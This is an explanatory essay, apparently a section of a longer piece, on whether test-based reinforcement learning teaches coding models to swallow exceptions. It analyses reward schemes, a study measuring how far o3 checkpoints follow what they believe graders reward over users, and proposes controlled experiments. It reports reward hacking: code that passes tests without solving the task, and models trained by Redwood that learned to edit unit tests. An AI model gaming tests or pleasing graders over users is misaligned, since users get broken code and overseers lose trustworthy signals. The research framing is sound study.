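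Whether test-based training favours swallowed exceptions depends on how the developers score a program that fails. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024) uses a graded reward taken from earlier work: +1 if the program passes all its tests, −0.3 if it fails any, −0.6 if it stops with a runtime error and −1 if it does not compile. A simpler scheme gives 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. *ReST-RL* (2025) bases its reward on the share of tests passed.

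Suppose a program gives the right answer in nine tests out of ten and hits an exception in the tenth:

| What happens in the tenth test | Graded reward | Pass or fail | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | −0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| It swallows the exception and returns a wrong answer | −0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| It swallows the exception and the fallback value is correct | +1 | 1 | 1.0 |

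Under the graded reward, code that swallows the exception scores 0.3 higher even though its answer is still wrong. Under the other two rewards, it scores no higher unless the fallback value happens to be the answer the test expects.

If *q* is the probability that the fallback makes the program pass, the expected gain from swallowing is:

graded reward: *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−0.3) − (−0.6) = 0.3 + 1.3*q*

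pass or fail: *q*

When *q* is 5%, the gain is 0.365 with graded rewards and 0.05 with pass/fail rewards. A crash and a pass are 1.6 points apart on the graded scale instead of 1, but after adjusting for that, the graded incentive is still more than four times as strong.

A fallback value can be correct surprisingly easily. Here a function looks up how many packets of a tea the shop has:

```python
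def packets_in_stock(product):
    try:
        with open("stock.json") as file:
            return json.load(file)[product]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If a test looks up a tea that the shop has never sold and expects 0, this function passes. Without the handler, Python would raise a `KeyError` and the test would fail. The function also returns 0 if the stock file is missing, but the model loses no reward for that unless a test removes the file. *TritonRL* (2025) notes that unit tests often miss edge cases, so a model can learn to write code that passes without solving the task.

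A handler for `KeyError` alone would earn the same reward, as would a check for the product's name. A pass-or-fail reward therefore favours handling the unknown tea, but doesn't favour catching every exception over these narrower fixes. Training may still favour the broad catch in practice because it works even when the model cannot tell which exception to expect.

Tests can also discourage swallowing exceptions. The pytest test from earlier passes only if a missing price file raises `FileNotFoundError`, so the defensive version of the price function would earn no reward. Training that lets a model run and revise its code may have a similar effect, since a swallowed exception removes the error message that would have helped the model find its mistake.

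It is hard to say which of these incentives shaped today's models, because the major AI companies disclose little about the exact rewards they used. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reports that CodeRL, a 2022 research system, used graded penalties, and that CodeRL and two later systems all based their rewards on functional correctness.

### How far a reward could change a habit

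The sandbox paper's training objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model:

objective = average of [*r* − *β* × log(*π*(program) / *π*₀(program))]

Here *r* is the reward, *π* is the probability that the model being trained writes a given program, *π*₀ is the original model's probability for the same program, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If training fully maximised this objective, each program's probability would be proportional to *π*₀ × exp(*r*/*β*).

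Suppose the model cannot solve a task, and 90% of its programs crash while the other 10% swallow the exception and return a wrong answer. The graded reward multiplies the odds of swallowing by exp(0.3/*β*). When *β* is 0.1, the odds rise about 20-fold, and the share of programs that swallow the exception rises from 10% to 69%. When *β* is 0.3, the share rises only to 23%. Under a pass-or-fail reward, it stays at 10% because both kinds of program earn zero.

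On a task the model can sometimes solve, the reward favors a passing program far more strongly. With *β* at 0.1, the graded reward multiplies the odds of a passing program over a quietly wrong one by exp(13), or about 440,000. The reward for hiding crashes would therefore matter mainly on tasks that are too hard for the model. But the same network writes the code for every task, so a habit it learns on hard tasks could spread to easy ones.

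Real training stops well short of this optimum, and it can only reinforce programs that the model already writes occasionally. Even so, rewarding a superficial property does make it more common. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared rewards with and without a compiler signal in translation between Java and Python. In all three comparisons, adding the signal raised the share of programs that compiled, in one case from 67.4% to 73.2%.

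An early result on runtime errors fits the popular theory less well. *CodeRL* (2022) reports that after reinforcement learning, programs were less likely to contain compile errors but more likely to contain runtime errors. Some programs that would previously not have compiled presumably now ran far enough to crash. Still, if the model had learned to wrap everything in handlers, runtime errors should have become rare. This is weak evidence about current models, because CodeRL used a much older model on programming exercises that seldom need a handler.

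### The missing comparison

Researchers could test the effect of reinforcement learning directly by giving the same coding tasks to successive versions of one model and counting the exception handlers in their code. A base model has learned only to predict text, an instruction-tuned version has also learned from examples of good answers, and a later version has gone through reinforcement learning. Comparing the three would show at which stage broad catches and swallowed exceptions became more common.

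No published study appears to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning on exception handling. Parris lists a comparison between base models and models trained on human feedback as a next step. The GitHub studies can't substitute for that comparison because they identify products such as Copilot or Claude, not training stages. Comparing successive commercial models doesn't isolate reinforcement learning either, because a new model usually also differs in size, training data and instructions.

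### An experiment on what graders supposedly prefer

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It examines whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had access to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

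The researchers changed the checkpoints' beliefs by training them on invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and internal memos. In one set, the documents said that OpenAI's code graders reward one style of Python while another party prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy of the checkpoint on documents with the preferences swapped. The other party was the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, and the researchers also used documents in which these three conflicted with one another.

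Defensive coding was one of the three styles. The documents presented it as a choice between `try` blocks that return a fallback value and direct code that fails at once, for example through an `assert` statement. The other two choices were whether to build lists with comprehensions or loops, and whether to use single or double quotation marks.

The documents described only what the parties preferred, never how a model behaves, so the model had no example to copy. Naming two opposed parties also let the researchers tell whom the model was trying to please. They could not tell in preliminary experiments with only one party, because a model often assumed that other parties shared that party's preference.

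Højmark and colleagues then had each copy write code and measured how often the style appeared. Suppose a checkpoint uses `try` blocks in 70% of its programs when the documents say that the grader wants them and users do not, and in 40% when the preferences are swapped. The researchers convert each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and subtract:

ln(0.70 / 0.30) − ln(0.40 / 0.60) = 0.847 − (−0.405) = 1.25

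A positive gap means that the code follows the grader more than the users. A gap of 1.25 means that the odds of a `try` block are 3.5 times as high when the grader supposedly wants one. Log-odds show changes more clearly in styles that are already very common or very rare. For example, a rise from 95% to 98% is only three percentage points but gives a gap of 0.95. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, defines the measure as the plain difference between the rates, which would be 30 points in the first example.

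For every checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies to cover all the styles, pairs of parties and directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over the three styles and all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and the latest checkpoint, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. The table shows the estimated probability that the grader's gap grew:

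| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python functions | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Coding after a promise not to use a tool | over 99.9% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 17.1% | 88.6% | over 99.9% |
| Exercises in an agent environment | 65.8% | 80.6% | 59.8% |
| Average of all 14 sets | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

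The evidence is weakest for the exercises in an agent environment, which are the tasks most like ordinary work with a coding agent. Many of the other tasks involve unusual conflicts, such as whether to falsify a report. The researchers included them partly because they expected ambiguous situations to make models reason more about grading.

Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning, which could have widened the gap even if their tendency to please the grader had not increased. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only programs for which the model's reasoning stated the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each opponent. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's programs in each of the ten added sets of tasks, so the result rests on few cases.

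The increase also depends on how the researchers introduced the preferences. When they stated the preferences in the prompt, the later checkpoint did not consistently follow the grader more than the early one did. They think this is because the later checkpoint more often reasoned about whether it was in a test, and they found that it also followed ordinary instructions less well. That explanation is reasonable, but the main finding still relies on the invented documents and on a single training run.

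### What it shows about defensive coding

A model can be very sensitive to its grader's preferences without writing many exception handlers. The experiment measured how much the code changed when the supposed preference changed, and the documents pushed half of the copies away from `try` blocks. A larger gap therefore means more handlers when the grader supposedly prefers them and fewer when it doesn't. If real training rewarded code that lets exceptions through, the same sensitivity would help. Karpathy's petition asked for more or less that kind of reward.

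The published gaps for o3 are averages over the three styles. If the gaps for quotation marks and list comprehensions each rose from 0.5 to 2 while the gap for defensive coding stayed at 0.5, the average would still triple, from 0.5 to 1.5. So the o3 checkpoints may not have become any more sensitive on exception handling.

The researchers do report defensive coding separately for two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train a version of each on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both versions had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python functions, these versions had larger gaps than the original models for all three styles, including defensive coding. This fits the idea that training on tests makes a model more responsive to what a grader supposedly wants.

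But on the tasks that involve a promise, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote a `try` block, in its original form or after the extra training on tests. The documents made no difference, and only about 1% of the relevant samples mentioned their claims. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because both versions had also learned from the documents and Kimi's developers had probably already used reinforcement learning. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that rewarding passed tests always leads a model to write too many exception handlers. A model that can edit the test also depends less on suppressing exceptions to pass it.

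The most relevant result is in an appendix, where the researchers checked the o3 checkpoints before any training on documents. They describe the rate of `try` blocks in short Python functions as "similarly close to the edge" (near 0% or 100%) at all four checkpoints. The ordinary rate of handlers therefore seems to have changed little as reinforcement learning continued.

That counts somewhat against the popular belief that reinforcement learning made the habit worse, but how much depends on whether the rate was near 0% or near 100%. If it was near 0%, this training run did not produce the habit on these tasks. If it was near 100%, the habit was already present at the earliest checkpoint and could hardly increase. That checkpoint had already undergone some reinforcement learning, so the training could have created the habit before the measurements began.

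The measure is also a poor fit for the complaint, because it records whether a program uses `try` blocks rather than assertions, and the researchers define the defensive style as catching specific exceptions. A model could replace all its narrow handlers with `except Exception` during training and still have the same score at every checkpoint. The short tasks, such as picking out the names that begin with A, also contain very little that could fail.

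### Other causes of the same habit

Models learn from human code before reinforcement learning begins, and human programmers swallow exceptions too, though Parris found fewer cases in their files than in the agents'. Velasco and colleagues found that CodeLlama and Mistral already gave broad catches a high probability in 2023, before training on tests became common. Imitation can explain where the habit came from, but it explains less well why a model would write more bad handlers than people do, unless its training data contained an unusual amount of such code. As AI-written code accumulates on GitHub, new models may also be learning the habit from older ones.

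Training on human preferences could have strengthened the habit of wrapping everything in `try` blocks, as Parris argues. However, the ChatGPT models of 2023 had already gone through such training, and it evidently wasn't enough to give them the habit. They handled too few exceptions in Ren and colleagues' tests, and in Cotroneo and colleagues' Java comparison they wrote fewer generic handlers than people did. Later training may have had a stronger effect, particularly where other models did the rating, since model judges tend to favour elaborate answers. A rater who reads code without running it may also mistake extra handlers for care.

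The timing fits RLVR better, because the complaints and the large counts of broad catches mostly concern models from 2025, when companies were training heavily on coding tasks. But programmers also moved from chat windows to agents around then, so the prompts, the software and the kind of work changed along with the models.

Prompts alone can have a large effect on exception handling. Ren and colleagues' general reminder about exceptions led ChatGPT to write more needless `try` blocks. Agent software adds instructions that the programmer may never see, and a line asking for robust code could have the same effect. An agent working alone can't ask anyone whether a file might be missing, so it may write code to handle that possibility. One person who replied to Karpathy blamed the race to keep agents running for as long as possible, and another asked to see the prompt.

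Longer programs would contain more bad handlers even if the model's habits stayed the same. Claude Opus 5 wrote 2.3 times as much code as its predecessor on Sonar's tasks. If a model used to write 10 handlers per task, 3 of them too broad, and now writes 23 with the same share too broad, the programmer has about 7 to fix. That is a nuisance, and it would make the model seem more afraid of exceptions than before.

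Reinforcement learning may also increase exception handling by favoring longer, more thorough programs. The reward applies to the whole program, so training reinforces a handler that never ran during the tests along with the lines that produced the right answer. If thorough programs pass more often and also contain more handlers, training will make handlers more common even though they contributed nothing. Reinforcement learning would then have caused the increase without making the model afraid of crashes.

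### An experiment that could decide it

A cheap first step would be to take an open model whose developers have released every training stage and count the handlers at each one, using the same prompt and no agent software. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human code | The base model already writes as many bad handlers as the final one |
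| Preference training | The share of bad handlers rises when training on ratings begins |
| Training on tests | The share rises during reinforcement learning on code |
| Prompts and agent software | The share differs little between stages but rises when the prompt or software changes |
| Longer programs | The number per task rises, but the share of handlers that are bad does not |

This would show when the habit appeared but not exactly why, because developers change the data and the tasks between stages as well as the training method. To isolate the reward, researchers would have to start several copies from the same checkpoint and train them on the same coding tasks, varying only the score:

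| Copy | Reward |
|---|---|
| Graded | +1 for a pass, −0.3 for a wrong answer, −0.6 for a crash |
| Pass or fail | 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 |
| Failure tests | 1 only if the program passes and also reports deliberately injected failures to its caller |
| Random | A score unrelated to the code |

The random reward is a control for changes caused by further training itself. Each reward would need several training runs, because two runs with the same reward can differ by chance, and a single run would not reveal this even with thousands of handlers to count. The researchers would then test every copy on new tasks, with the same measures and injected failures as in a fair comparison between models. They should also report the number of handlers per operation that can fail, because training could change how often a model writes handlers as well as how good they are.

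If swallowed exceptions increased only under the graded reward, the extra penalty for crashing would be the likely cause. If they also increased under the pass-or-fail reward, but not under the random one, that would suggest the cause was tests that accept fallback values. If all four copies changed equally, the reward would not be responsible. If the copy trained with failure tests wrote code that swallowed fewer exceptions than it did before training, developers could use such tests to reduce the problem, whatever its cause.

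Testing Parris's theory requires a separate comparison, in which people rate pairs of programs and the researchers train further copies on the ratings. One group of raters would see only the code, and the other would also see what happened when it ran. If raters punish crashes, the habit should grow mainly in the copies trained on the second group's ratings. If they reward handlers for looking careful, it should grow at least as much in the copies trained on the first group's ratings.

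A small open model might respond differently from a large commercial one, so a company would ideally repeat the test on its own models. OpenAI could learn something without training a new model by giving the four o3 checkpoints it already has tasks that involve files and network connections, then counting the broad catches.
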